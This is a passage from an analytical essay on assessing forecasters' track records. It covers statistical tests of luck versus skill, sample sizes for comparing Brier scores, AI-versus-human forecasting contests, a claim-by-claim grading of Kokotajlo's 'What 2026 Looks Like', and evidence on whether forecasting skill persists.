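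Some economists may also have made extreme forecasts deliberately. Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, studied the same newspaper's panel because earlier work suggested that professionals may have reasons to make more extreme forecasts than accuracy justifies. A forecaster seeking attention might make an extreme forecast while knowing that the average is a better guess. Denrell said the panel had no incentive to be optimistic, but its members could still have had an incentive to stand out.

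The result also depends on extreme outcomes being rare. In AI the average forecast has sometimes been wrong by a factor of two, as it was for revenue in 2025. If the average is often far too low, someone who regularly forecasts 20 per cent above it may be better informed, so the consensus is not necessarily more accurate.

### What fund managers' records show

Investment funds provide much more data on luck than AI forecasters do. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, studied 3,156 American share funds between January 1984 and September 2006. They estimated how far each fund had beaten or lagged a comparable passive portfolio, which holds a broad mix of shares. They then subtracted each fund's average advantage from its monthly returns to create an imaginary history in which no fund truly beat that portfolio.

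They drew months at random from this history, recalculated every fund's record, and repeated the process 10,000 times. Each run used the same months for all the funds, so funds that tended to rise and fall together still did so. The results show how impressive the best records look when only luck separates the funds. The table gives each record as the fund's estimated advantage divided by its standard error, a measure of how far luck could have moved the estimate.

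| Position among the funds | Luck alone | Actual, after fees | Actual, before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| Median | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th percentile | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

After fees, even funds at the 99th percentile did about as well as luck would produce if every manager had just enough skill to cover the costs. Before fees, the best and worst records were more extreme than luck would produce, so managers seemed to differ in skill, though modestly. Fama and French estimated that even before fees, fewer than 16 per cent of funds had a true advantage above 1.25 percentage points a year.

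An earlier study by Kosowski and others used a method similar to Fama and French's and found that a substantial fraction of funds outperformed. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tested both methods on simulated funds whose true skill they knew. Kosowski's method too often found skill where there was none, which partly vindicated Fama and French. But Fama and French's method too often missed real skill, because it sometimes drew very few months for funds with short histories, and so few months can produce extreme results. With corrected methods, Harvey and Liu reached a conclusion somewhere between the two earlier ones.

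Organisers of large forecasting tournaments could run the same kind of test by simulating many seasons with equally skilled entrants and the same links between questions, then checking whether the real leaders finished further ahead than the simulated ones. This would be more informative than studying the winner's methods, because someone would win even if all the entrants were equally skilled.

### How many questions are enough?

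To compare two forecasters who answer the same questions, one takes the difference between their Brier scores on each question and averages the differences. Luck moves this average by a typical amount of *s* ÷ √*n*, its standard error, where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences and *n* is the number of questions. If we want the true gap, *d*, to be at least twice as large as the standard error, we need:

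*n ≈ (2s ÷ d)²*

Suppose the true gap is 0.02 and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. Then *n* is (0.30 ÷ 0.02)², or 225. Small gaps are expensive to detect, because halving the gap quadruples the number of questions:

| True gap in average Brier score | Questions needed when *s* is 0.15 |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 36 |
| 0.02 | 225 |
| 0.01 | 900 |

These figures are minimums. With 225 questions and a true gap of 0.02, the observed gap would still fall short of two standard errors about half the time. Detecting the gap four times out of five would take about 440 questions. The number needed also depends on *s*, which one should calculate from the forecasters' actual scores. If two forecasters nearly always agree, *s* is small and comparing them takes fewer questions.

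The formula also assumes that questions are independent. If the differences on separate questions have an average correlation of just 0.01, the effective number of questions can never exceed 100, so no number of them could match 225 independent ones. Rare events are an even bigger problem. For Sempere's two forecasters, one giving a 2 per cent chance each year and the other zero, the formula requires nearly 800 years of results.

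### AI forecasters in short contests

People and AI systems compete each season in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten. If *s* is 0.15, fifty questions can reliably reveal only gaps of about 0.04 or more. With a true gap of 0.02, the worse of two forecasters would finish ahead about one time in six. The Cup has its own points system, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that small differences in rank mean little.

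In the spring 2026 Cup, humans came first and second and Preseen's system came third. On 5 September an AI won the summer Cup, the first time this had happened, and other AIs came second and fifth, as Hindustan Times reports. Metaculus forecasters had given an AI only a 15 per cent chance of winning. Preseen's system was 40th partway through the summer contest and did not finish in the top five. AIs as a group therefore did better in summer, even though the top AI from spring did worse.

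Luck doesn't fully explain these rankings. At that intermediate point, two humans and two AI systems from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. If 200 people and systems had entered both contests and luck alone had ranked them, the average number of repeats in the top ten would have been only 0.5. The Cups seem to distinguish good forecasters from ordinary ones, though they cannot reliably rank the good ones.

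Comparing the best AI with the best human also involves picking the winners after the results are known. If many companies enter several systems each, one will probably have a lucky season. A fairer test would compare an AI system and a human team chosen beforehand, on the same questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes the recent tournaments as more like "exhibition results" than stringent contests, although its author works with Preseen and had an interest in presenting the results as stronger evidence.

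Contests in 2024 and 2025 show how wide the margins of error can be. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the results of four quarterly comparisons between professional forecasters and bots:

| Quarter | Bots' points behind professionals | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | 11.3 | 0.7 to 21.8 |
| October to December 2024 | 8.9 | −1 to 18.8 |
| January to March 2025 | 17.7 | 7.0 to 28.3 |
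| April to June 2025 | 20.0 | 11.4 to 28.6 |

In the second quarter alone, the difference between bots and professionals was not statistically significant. The next two quarters suggest that this result described their abilities poorly. The figures also don't show that the bots became worse in early 2025, because the increase from 8.9 to 17.7 is only slightly larger than its standard error.

The same problem affects claims of "parity". In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* claimed results on ForecastBench that were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* made the same claim about several models. But failing to find a difference doesn't show that two forecasters are equally good. If an AI trails a human by 0.01 over fifty questions and *s* is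 0.15, the 95 per cent interval runs from the AI being better by about 0.03 to its being worse by about 0.05. A claim of parity needs an interval narrow enough to exclude any gap that would matter.

Human experts have the same difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The tournament had 169 participants, but that does not make up for having only 38 outcomes to check.

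Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench compares AI systems, which keep improving, with human forecasts from 2024. The company has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. When two forecasters answer different questions, some of the gap between their scores comes from one set being harder. If each forecaster's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, detecting a gap of 0.02 takes about 1,250 questions per forecaster. Statistical adjustments for difficulty can reduce that number, but then the result depends on the adjustments.

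Testing AI systems on questions about the past is an easy way to get a large sample. But *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on papers that claim AI has beaten superforecasters on such questions, because the systems can come across information about the outcomes during their research. A larger sample doesn't correct that error and only makes the wrong answer look more precise.

By autumn 2026, several kinds of evidence suggested that the best AI systems were close to the best human forecasters on ordinary short-term questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* goes further and says they equal or beat top humans. It is reasonable to conclude from the results that they equal top humans, but the claim that they beat them depends heavily on one Cup. At about fifty questions a season, a single system would need more than a year to answer 225, and its developers would probably replace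 it before then.

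## A worked assessment of the 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay offers far fewer outcomes to grade than a forecasting contest, but the dates for nearly all its predictions have now passed. A reader can therefore restate its main claims, check them, estimate how hard each was to predict, and compare the overall result with how well an informed guesser would have done.

### How Kokotajlo wrote it

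Kokotajlo thinks he began the essay at a remote workshop held by AI Impacts, a small research group that tries to forecast the future of AI. He told the journalist Jasmine Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025) that many other participants wrote fiction about a character's day, while he wrote a timeline with dates. He guessed that the first version took a couple of hours and the published one about two months of half-time work, but said his memory was rusty.

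He wrote a history of 2022, supposed that it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued this way to 2026. Errors build up quickly in such a chain. If each of the five years had a 70 per cent chance of staying roughly on course, the whole story would have about a 17 per cent chance of doing so.

Kokotajlo made only modest claims for *What 2026 looks like*. He said he knew of no equally detailed story that was clearly more plausible, and he admitted keeping some events that seemed implausible to him because he could think of nothing better. However, the original title called the story his "median future", a phrase he later removed. It seems fair to treat each event as his best guess at the time, but not as something he was sure of.

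### Spicer's marks

The fullest independent grading is *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, in which Spicer marked the claims about 2022, 2023 and 2024:

| Mark | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly correct or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| All claims | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The share of fully correct predictions fell from 78 per cent for 2022 to 50 per cent for 2023 and 44 per cent for 2024, as one would expect when each year of the story depends on the one before.

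The bottom row of Spicer's own table gives 8 partly correct and 6 wrong. The figures in that row add up to 33, but the three years add up to 35. A reader noticed the mistake but wrongly concluded that the total should be 37. Spicer had found 33 claims before a language model pointed out two more, and he probably added those two to the row for 2022 and forgot to change the totals. If so, he first found seven claims for 2022 and marked them all correct. Despite reading carefully, he would have missed the only two claims for that year that were not fully correct, one of them partly correct and the other wrong.

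Spicer also reports an average mark of 1.43 out of 2, but the marks in his table average 1.34. Nineteen claims received two marks and nine received one, for a total of 47 marks across 35 claims. He changed several marks after showing them to Eli Lifland, so one of the two averages may come from an earlier version.

These marks are useful only as a first pass. Spicer spent about an hour on them, or less than two minutes per claim, and relied mostly on intuition with an occasional quick search. Lifland, the only other person to influence the marks, was Kokotajlo's colleague and did not review every claim carefully. Spicer also had OpenAI's o3-mini grade the claims, but its marks for correctness differed from his by 0.75 on average. Simply marking every claim for 2022 and 2023 correct would have given an average difference of only about 0.47.

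Spicer compared the results with Arb's marks for Isaac Asimov, who averaged 0.82 for correctness. Spicer called the comparison somewhat unfair, because Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average and Kokotajlo at most about three. The graders were also different, and Arb had to supply dates for many of the older predictions.

The comparison looks even weaker when difficulty is taken into account. Both gradings multiply correctness by difficulty, and the average product was 3.37 for Kokotajlo and 2.50 for Asimov. Dividing each product by the average correctness gives the typical difficulty of the claims that earned marks, which is about 2.4 or 2.5 for Kokotajlo, depending on the average used, and about 3.0 for Asimov. On these scales, Kokotajlo was right more often than Asimov, but about easier things. A better comparison would be with other people who wrote in 2021 about the next five years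 of AI.

### Ten claims in testable form

The ten claims below cover the essay's main subjects from 2023 to 2026. They include its most famous successes and nearly all its obvious failures, so a smaller share of them probably came true than of the essay's claims overall.

| Subject and year | Kokotajlo's words | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, 2024 | "something like 5x10^25 FLOPs" | The largest training run finished by the end of 2024 used between 2.5 and 10 × 10²⁵ calculations |
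| Revenue, 2023 | "high enough to recoup training costs within a year or so" | A leading model brings in more than its training cost within about a year |
| Notes to self, 2025 | "What's cool is making them run longer" | At least three leading developers sell models that write long notes to themselves before answering |
| Cooperating models, 2025 | "in bureaucracies of various designs" | At least two leading developers sell products in which several models share a task |
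| Diplomacy, 2025 | "AIs can now play Diplomacy as well as human experts" | By the end of 2025, an AI matches expert players, negotiation included |
| Game-playing assistants, 2026 | "play some set of video games online with you" | A leading company sells a general assistant that plays several video games with its users |
| Chip controls, 2024 | "China and USA are in a full-on chip battle now" | The United States restricts chip exports to China, and China restricts exports in return |
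| New chip factories, 2024 | "The chip shortage starts to finally let up" | New factories for advanced AI chips open by the end of 2024 and ease the shortage |
| Propaganda, 2024 | "boosted by AI-enabled astroturfing" | Fake accounts using AI promote at least a fifth of political posts on large American social networks |
| Split internet, 2026 | "The Internet is now divided into territories" | Most Western users keep to services run on one political side's rules |

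Some of the thresholds, such as a fifth of political posts, are arbitrary. Another grader could choose different ones, but each version could at least have turned out false.

### What developers built and sold

The essay's best numerical prediction is its figure for training compute. In June 2024, Epoch AI's central estimate for the largest training run so far was exactly the predicted 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. Spicer rated the prediction among the most impressive, although he had at first checked it against a model trained with 3.5 × 10²⁴ calculations, about a fourteenth of the predicted figure. He changed the entry after a reader suggested Grok-2, at 3 × 10²⁵. The prediction was only narrowly right, because early in January 2025 Elon Musk announced that his company xAI had finished the main training of Grok 3 with ten times as much compute as Grok-2, which would be about six times Kokotajlo's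 figure.

In August 2021 people knew that GPT-3 had used about 3 × 10²³ calculations, so Kokotajlo was predicting roughly 160-fold growth in four years. Published trends made large growth likely but allowed a wide range of figures. An informed guesser might have had a 10 to 30 per cent chance of coming within a factor of two of the actual figure.

Kokotajlo also wrote that developers would train nothing substantially bigger in 2024, and Spicer put this among the best predictions too. Collier told Kokotajlo that developers had trained some bigger models that year, and Kokotajlo agreed. Nobody had defined "substantially bigger", which is a good reason to score the number instead.

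Kokotajlo's revenue claim came true as worded. By Collier's account, training a leading model cost more than $100 million, and OpenAI's revenue was over $2 billion a year by the end of 2023. Kokotajlo wrote "revenue", so a grader should not hold him to profit, even though OpenAI also had to pay its staff and run its models. In 2021 the article he cited put the world market for chatbots at about $2 billion a year, so this was a bold claim about sales. It was also partly built into his story, since companies would be unlikely to spend hundreds of millions on training unless they expected to get the money back. A range of 20 to 50 per cent seems reasonable.

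Kokotajlo put the next two claims in a single sentence. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek all offered models that wrote out long reasoning before answering. In 2021 some users had already noticed that GPT-3 did better at arithmetic when it wrote out the steps, but the papers that made the technique famous had not yet appeared. Few people would have expected it to replace increasing model size as the main trend, so a probability of 10 to 30 per cent is about right.

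A strict grader can object to the timing. Kokotajlo wrote that such notes still would not work "nearly as well as hoped" in 2024, but in September of that year OpenAI released o1, which made them work very well on mathematics and code. If the testable version has to cover both years, the prediction fails by a few months.

The prediction about cooperating models is easier to grade. In 2025 Anthropic sold a research tool in which one model directs several others, and xAI sold a version of Grok in which several copies work on a problem and compare answers. Kokotajlo had also imagined telling an assistant to build a professor's personal website, and Sun observed that a coding service can now do this from a one-sentence request. AI safety researchers had been discussing for years how to organise many copies of a model into something more capable, so the idea was familiar in his circle. It was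 less obvious that the idea would succeed commercially, and 20 to 50 per cent seems fair.

Lenient and strict graders differ most on the claim about Diplomacy. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 games in an online league and finished in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than once. The other players did not know they were facing a program. Kokotajlo told Collier that, as he recalled, its makers kept it anonymous because people who knew could have tricked it into giving up its position. A lenient grader can therefore say that AI reached expert level three years early, while a strict one can say that it never quite met the essay's description. Researchers at Facebook had already reported human-level play in a version without negotiation, so there was perhaps a 40 to 80 per cent chance that an informed guesser would have expected success by 2025.

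The game-playing companion that the essay predicted has not arrived. General models finished whole Pokémon games in 2026, one in about 50 hours, but they played alone, and the leading companies do not seem to have made playing alongside users part of their assistants. Kokotajlo sensibly explained to Collier that processing live video is very expensive and that a company would earn little extra by offering such a companion. He thought he should have done more rough arithmetic about the business. By 2021 programs had beaten professionals at complex video games, so a guesser could have made the same mistake, but one who simply doubted that such a specific product would reach consumers would have been right. A guesser's chance of being right was perhaps 50 to 80 per cent.

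He was much closer on assistants in general, a prediction Collier called "very spot-on". He wrote that the age of the AI assistant would dawn in 2026 and that assistants would finally do serious economic work. The direction was clearly right, and OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025. But "dawned" has no threshold, so a grader could have dated the change as early as 2023 or as late as 2028.

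### Chips, politics and public life

Kokotajlo's essay has the United States and China in a chip battle "now", in 2024. That was true, and China had by then restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, lists the prediction among the essay's errors because the main American controls came in late 2022, and Collier also described it as two years out. But it is a miss only if "now" means that the battle had just begun.

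The prediction was not hard in either case. The United States had put tariffs on Chinese chips in 2018 and had cut the Chinese company Huawei off from many suppliers by 2020. An informed guesser had about a 50 to 80 per cent chance of expecting the dispute to grow.

The prediction about new chip factories clearly failed. Spicer counted seven that opened between 2022 and 2024, of which three seemed able to make chips useful for AI and none could make the most advanced ones. Collier thought that nearly all the relevant projects had fallen behind schedule, while shortages grew worse, especially of the fast memory that AI chips need. The pandemic shortage of ordinary chips did end, but partly because people bought fewer phones and computers, and Kokotajlo had written that demand would not be the reason.

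In 2021 chipmakers were announcing large new factories in Arizona, and many people made the essay's mistake of expecting supply to catch up. A guesser had perhaps a 20 to 50 per cent chance of avoiding it. The essay's later prediction of a "new chip shortage" in 2026 is half right, since there is a shortage, but for AI chips the old one never ended.

The long passages on propaganda were the least accurate. Kokotajlo expected Russia, political campaigns and technology companies to use AI to change people's opinions on a large scale, and he expected this to divide the internet among the Western left, the Western right, China and Russia. Nobody has good figures for how much political content AI promotes, but there is no sign of anything close to his description. He also mentioned in passing "the lead-up to Harris' election" in 2024. Kamala Harris did become the Democratic candidate, which few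 people would have predicted in 2021, but she lost. Alexander's list of exceptions leaves this out.

Fear of AI propaganda was common in 2021, and the essay links to a report on how language models could help people spread disinformation. Someone guessing might have had a 20 to 50 per cent chance of predicting that AI propaganda would have a modest effect.

The prediction of a split internet was bolder. China already had a largely separate internet in 2021, and Russia blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter in 2022, so two of his four territories more or less exist. The new part concerned the West, where he imagined Mormons creating a "Christian Coalition" with its own email, payments and social network. Most informed people would have doubted that this could happen in five years, which gives the doubters a 70 to 90 per cent chance of being right.

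### Did the hype fade in 2024?

Kokotajlo predicted that excitement about AI would begin to fade in 2024 because the expectations of 2022 and 2023 had not come true. Spicer named this as one of the two predictions that seemed most wrong to him. A reader replied, "This seemed completely on the money to me, actually!" Thane Ruthenis also counted a relative lull in progress that year among the essay's successes.

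They can disagree so completely because the passage contains several claims. The first is about mood, and there is some evidence for it, since by the summer of 2024 investors and journalists were asking whether AI would ever repay its costs. But others were as excited as before, and nobody had agreed on a way to measure hype. Kokotajlo explained the mood by writing that most people who wanted chatbots were already using them and that growth had slowed. This explanation was plainly wrong, since OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023, 200 million in August 2024 and 300 million that December.

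The mood is too vague to grade and the claim about users is wrong, so a single mark for both would hide the difference. Even if a reader gives credit for the mood, the mechanism behind it failed, as it did with Diplomacy and the training of agents.

### Kokotajlo's own review

When Kokotajlo reviewed the essay with Collier in 2026, he said that he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years" of the steps from text prediction to chatbots, notes to self and agents. Some of his other dates, such as the one for Diplomacy, were far off.

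On propaganda he said, "I think I basically missed this." He was less sure why. His earlier explanation was that governments and companies had been slow to exploit the technology, but he told Collier that he now doubted this. He then suggested that he had extended a trend from 2021, when many technology companies seemed to favour the left in deciding what users could post, and that the trend had reversed. He also thought AI propaganda might be as widespread as he had predicted without anyone noticing. That may be true, but a forecast can't count as a success if nobody can detect the effect it predicted, and he said in the end that he was probably just wrong.

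He took longer to concede that his prediction of a split internet had failed. When Spicer published his marks in 2025, Kokotajlo agreed that the Mormon network "totally didn't happen", but joked that things might still be on track because Musk had bought Twitter and Donald Trump had founded a social network. A year later he told Collier, more accurately, that the prediction had failed, since plenty of people on the left still used Twitter. A reader of the interview argued that he had been right all along because flattering chatbots and recommendation systems shape opinion at a deeper level, but this argument changes the prediction to fit the outcome.

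Collier suggested that people who expect fast AI progress underestimate how long it takes to build physical things. Kokotajlo disagreed and pointed out that he had also predicted no self-driving cars. For 2023 he had written that they did not seem likely any time soon, but that year Waymo was already carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in Phoenix and San Francisco. This was another wrong prediction, but it supports his argument because he expected a physical technology to take longer than it did.

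He has also changed his mind in the wrong direction at least once. The essay predicted that public demand would push companies to let chatbots talk about their feelings. In October 2023 he instead expected companies to train their chatbots not to. By 2026 he thought the original prediction had been partly right. A reader who credits the 2021 prediction should also count the reversal, since anyone who asked him in late 2023 would have received the worse forecast.

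### Combining the ten results

| Claim | Lenient verdict | Strict verdict | Guesser's chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Right | Right | 10–30% |
| Revenue | Right | Right | 20–50% |
| Notes to self | Right | Wrong | 10–30% |
| Cooperating models | Right | Right | 20–50% |
| Diplomacy | Right | Wrong | 40–80% |
| Game-playing assistants | Wrong | Wrong | 50–80% |
| Chip controls | Right | Wrong | 50–80% |
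| New chip factories | Wrong | Wrong | 20–50% |
| Propaganda | Wrong | Wrong | 20–50% |
| Split internet | Wrong | Wrong | 70–90% |

Where Kokotajlo was wrong, the last column gives the chance that the guesser would have expected what happened. The chances in that column add up to about three to six correct guesses out of ten. Kokotajlo was right six times on the lenient verdicts.

He was right three times on the strict verdicts. The guesser's total falls too, to between about two and five, because the guesser would have had perhaps a 5 to 20 per cent chance of getting each of the three stricter versions right.

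To turn this into a likelihood ratio, one has to say how much better a skilled forecaster would be. Suppose that skill triples a person's odds of being right on each question. Where a guesser has a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, a skilled forecaster then has odds of 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent. If *p* is the guesser's chance, a right answer multiplies the odds of skill by 3 ÷ (1 + 2*p*) and a wrong one by 1 ÷ (1 + 2*p*). For the whole set:

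*multiplier = 3 to the power of the number right ÷ the product of (1 + 2p) over all the questions*

Low values of *p* help the forecaster everywhere, because hits then count for more and misses cost less.

The claims are also linked. Kokotajlo later explained that he had started from a few trends and that "the story was flesh on those bones". Training compute and revenue both depend on companies continuing to spend more on larger models. Notes to self and cooperating models come from one idea about how to get more out of a model, and he expected propaganda to cause the split internet. A simple allowance is to count each pair with the same verdict as one result, using the lower of the two chances. The table gives the multiplier for all ten claims and for the first six, which are about what developers would build and sell:

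| Assumptions | All ten | All ten, linked | First six | First six, linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient verdicts, low chances for the guesser | 7.6 | 4.0 | 24 | 5.2 |
| Lenient verdicts, high chances | 0.36 | 0.45 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Strict verdicts, low chances | 0.9 | 1.0 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| Strict verdicts, high chances | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The results depend most on the guesser's chances. Moving these from the low end of every range to the high end divides the first figure in the table by about 21, while changing the three disputed verdicts divides it by about 8. Linking the claims mostly pulls the results towards 1, because linked claims provide less evidence in either direction. The definition of skill matters less; if skill only doubled a person's odds, the 7.6 would fall to about 4.8.

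Anyone estimating the guesser's chances in 2026 already knows what happened, so hindsight bias has probably raised the estimates, which is a reason to prefer the lower half of each range. Kokotajlo's own remarks are a reason to prefer the upper half. He told Sun that dozens of people could probably have written an equally accurate essay but were too busy building AI or trying to make it safe. If several thousand people were following language models closely in 2021, a few dozen would be about one in a hundred, which is compatible with considerable skill. The high end is more appropriate for a reader who compares him only with his acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic.

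The verdict also depends on the subject of the claims. For the four about chips, politics and public life, even the most generous assumptions in the table, without links, cut the odds of skill to about a third. The six about AI products raise the odds in most versions. Dividing a record after seeing the results is risky, because some part will nearly always look good. But Spicer, using a longer list that stopped at 2024, also had the impression that the technical claims were more accurate than those about society.

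The lenient verdicts, with claims treated as linked, seem the most reasonable basis for judging Kokotajlo on AI products, although the verdict on Diplomacy could go either way. A reader who initially gave him a 10 per cent chance of being skilled at forecasting AI products would raise that to between about 15 and 37 per cent. That is a real increase, but much smaller than one would expect from the essay's reputation.

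Grading the rest of the essay would probably help him somewhat, since only 7 of the 35 claims that Spicer marked were wrong. But many of the remaining successes were easy. A hit that a guesser would have had an 80 per cent chance of making multiplies the odds of skill by only 1.15. Ten more such hits would raise the odds about fourfold if they were all independent, but they are not, so the increase would be smaller.

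## Whether past accuracy carries over to the next forecast

A forecaster's past skill is useful only if it lasts. Some scholars have doubted that it does, at least in politics. They think the world is so unpredictable that an accurate forecast is a lucky match between events and what the forecaster already believed. If so, this year's best forecasters should do no better than anyone else next year. Researchers have tested this with very large numbers of forecasts about world events, but there is much less evidence about AI forecasts.

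### Skill in the geopolitical tournaments

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, started a forecasting tournament between five university groups. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied 743 people who forecast for the most successful group, the Good Judgment Project. Over two seasons they made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. One question was whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011.

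All the participants had a degree and had taken about two hours of tests. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone, to work alone but see what others believed, or to work in teams of about 15, and trained some in reasoning about probabilities. Teamwork and training both improved accuracy. People also did better if they reasoned well, knew more about politics, kept an open mind and revised their forecasts often. The differences between forecasters were surprisingly consistent over time, which is the most important finding for judging a track record.

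AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* puts the correlation between one year's performance and the next at 0.65. If people's skill is constant and their luck in one year is unrelated to their luck in the next, about 65 per cent of the variation in a year's scores comes from lasting differences between them. The best guess about next year is then:

*expected advantage next year = 0.65 × advantage this year*

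A forecaster who beat the average by two standard deviations one year should expect to beat it by 1.3 the next, which is still a large advantage but about a third smaller.

The project called its best 2 per cent "superforecasters", and about 70 per cent of them kept that status from one year to the next. If scores followed a bell curve in both years, a correlation of 0.65 would put only about 27 per cent of them in the top 2 per cent again. One reason for the difference may be that scores don't follow a bell curve at the extremes. Another may be that the organisers placed each year's top performers together in elite teams, as *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports. Teamwork improves accuracy, so part of what looks like lasting individual skill may have come from better colleagues.

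In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) used two seasons of a later tournament to study when a track record becomes the best guide to future accuracy. Psychological tests helped predict who would do well when few questions had resolved, but past accuracy became the stronger predictor as results accumulated. By the same reasoning, a reader who knows only a few results from someone who forecasts AI should pay more attention to how that person reasons, and rely more on the record as it grows.

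A fair comparison also has to account for when people made their forecasts, because questions become easier as the deadline approaches. Someone who answers late can look more skilled than someone who answers early. People in these tournaments could also choose which questions to answer. Himmelstein and colleagues estimated skill more accurately by adjusting for timing and for differences between questions. AI commentators also choose what to predict and when, but usually nobody adjusts for those choices.

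### From months to years, and from politics to AI

Most tournament questions resolved within a few weeks or months, and results at longer range are less encouraging. Mellers and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Tetlock asked professionals to forecast events up to five years ahead from 1988, such as whether apartheid would end without violence or a coup would remove Mikhail Gorbachev. The experts often struggled to do better than simple statistical models, or even than chance. Some were less overconfident than others, especially those who drew on many ideas instead of one big theory, so some skill remained. But a correlation measured over months can't simply be applied to five-year forecasts.

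Finding out whether the best five-year forecasters stay the best takes a long time, because it requires two rounds of five-year forecasts from the same people. Hardly anyone who forecasts AI has completed even one round.

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on existential risk comes closest to testing whether general forecasting skill transfers to AI. Its superforecasters had earned that title by forecasting other subjects, yet they roughly matched the subject experts in overall accuracy. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. Their experience of ordinary politics and economics may have led them to expect too little change in an unusually fast-changing field.

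The institute also checked whether participants with better near-term forecasts had different views about long-term risk, and found no clear relationship, so short-term scores did not settle the argument about human extinction. Two people can agree about next year's test results but disagree completely about whether companies will be able to control much more capable systems, and we learn little about which of them is right by scoring them on the test results.

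### How 421 people did on AI in 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked people to forecast the coming year in AI. Epoch AI, working with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, later analysed the 421 responses. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and they were not representative of the public. Nearly three quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10 per cent chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

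The median forecasts on measurable questions were:

| Question | Best value before 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research engineering (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
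| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

On the four tests scored in percentages, the respondents' median forecast missed by about 10 points on average, while a forecast of no change would have missed by about 30. That baseline is easy to beat in a fast-moving field, but the respondents clearly knew more than that progress would continue, since they got the size of the gain nearly right on mathematics and research engineering.

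The respondents' forecasts were too low on hacking, computer use and revenue, and too high on software repair and public concern. Epoch AI found the miss on revenue the most striking. Although the group expected AI to transform the world within a few years, it forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue, and they reached $30.4 billion. The survey had supplied an outdated starting figure, but this explains only part of the miss, because even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion.

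Flaws in the test may partly explain the miss on software repair. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, because earlier analyses put the error rate at 5 to 10 per cent. But The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI later audited 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that solved everything correctly might have scored only about 84 per cent. A forecast of 88 per cent could therefore have been roughly right about what models could do, even though it was wrong about their scores.

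The respondents did worse on risk. OpenAI rates how dangerous its models are in several areas, and the survey asked whether each rating would rise. The median forecast was 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for models acting autonomously, and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose, which gives a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 per cent each time. This is very weak evidence, because the three questions are linked and one company's judgement settled them all. Still, many respondents had doubted that models would give useful help to people with only basic training in biology, and they were wrong.

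One year's survey can't show whether individual skill lasts, but two of the top results suggest that it might. Ajeya Cotra, whose work on computing trends Kokotajlo had used in 2021, came third, and Peter Wildeford, a regular top forecaster, came 14th. However, Epoch mentioned them because readers would know them, and it did not say how other well-known forecasters did. AI Digest ran another survey for 2026. If enough of the same people took part, matching their scores across the two years would give a correlation for AI forecasts to compare with the 0.65.

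The survey's findings also match the Forecasting Research Institute's result about long-term views. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. Those expecting a later date did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect a long wait either because they think test scores will rise slowly or because they think high scores will mean little. Only the first kind of sceptic would lose points when scores rise quickly.

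### *AI 2027* as a second test of Kokotajlo

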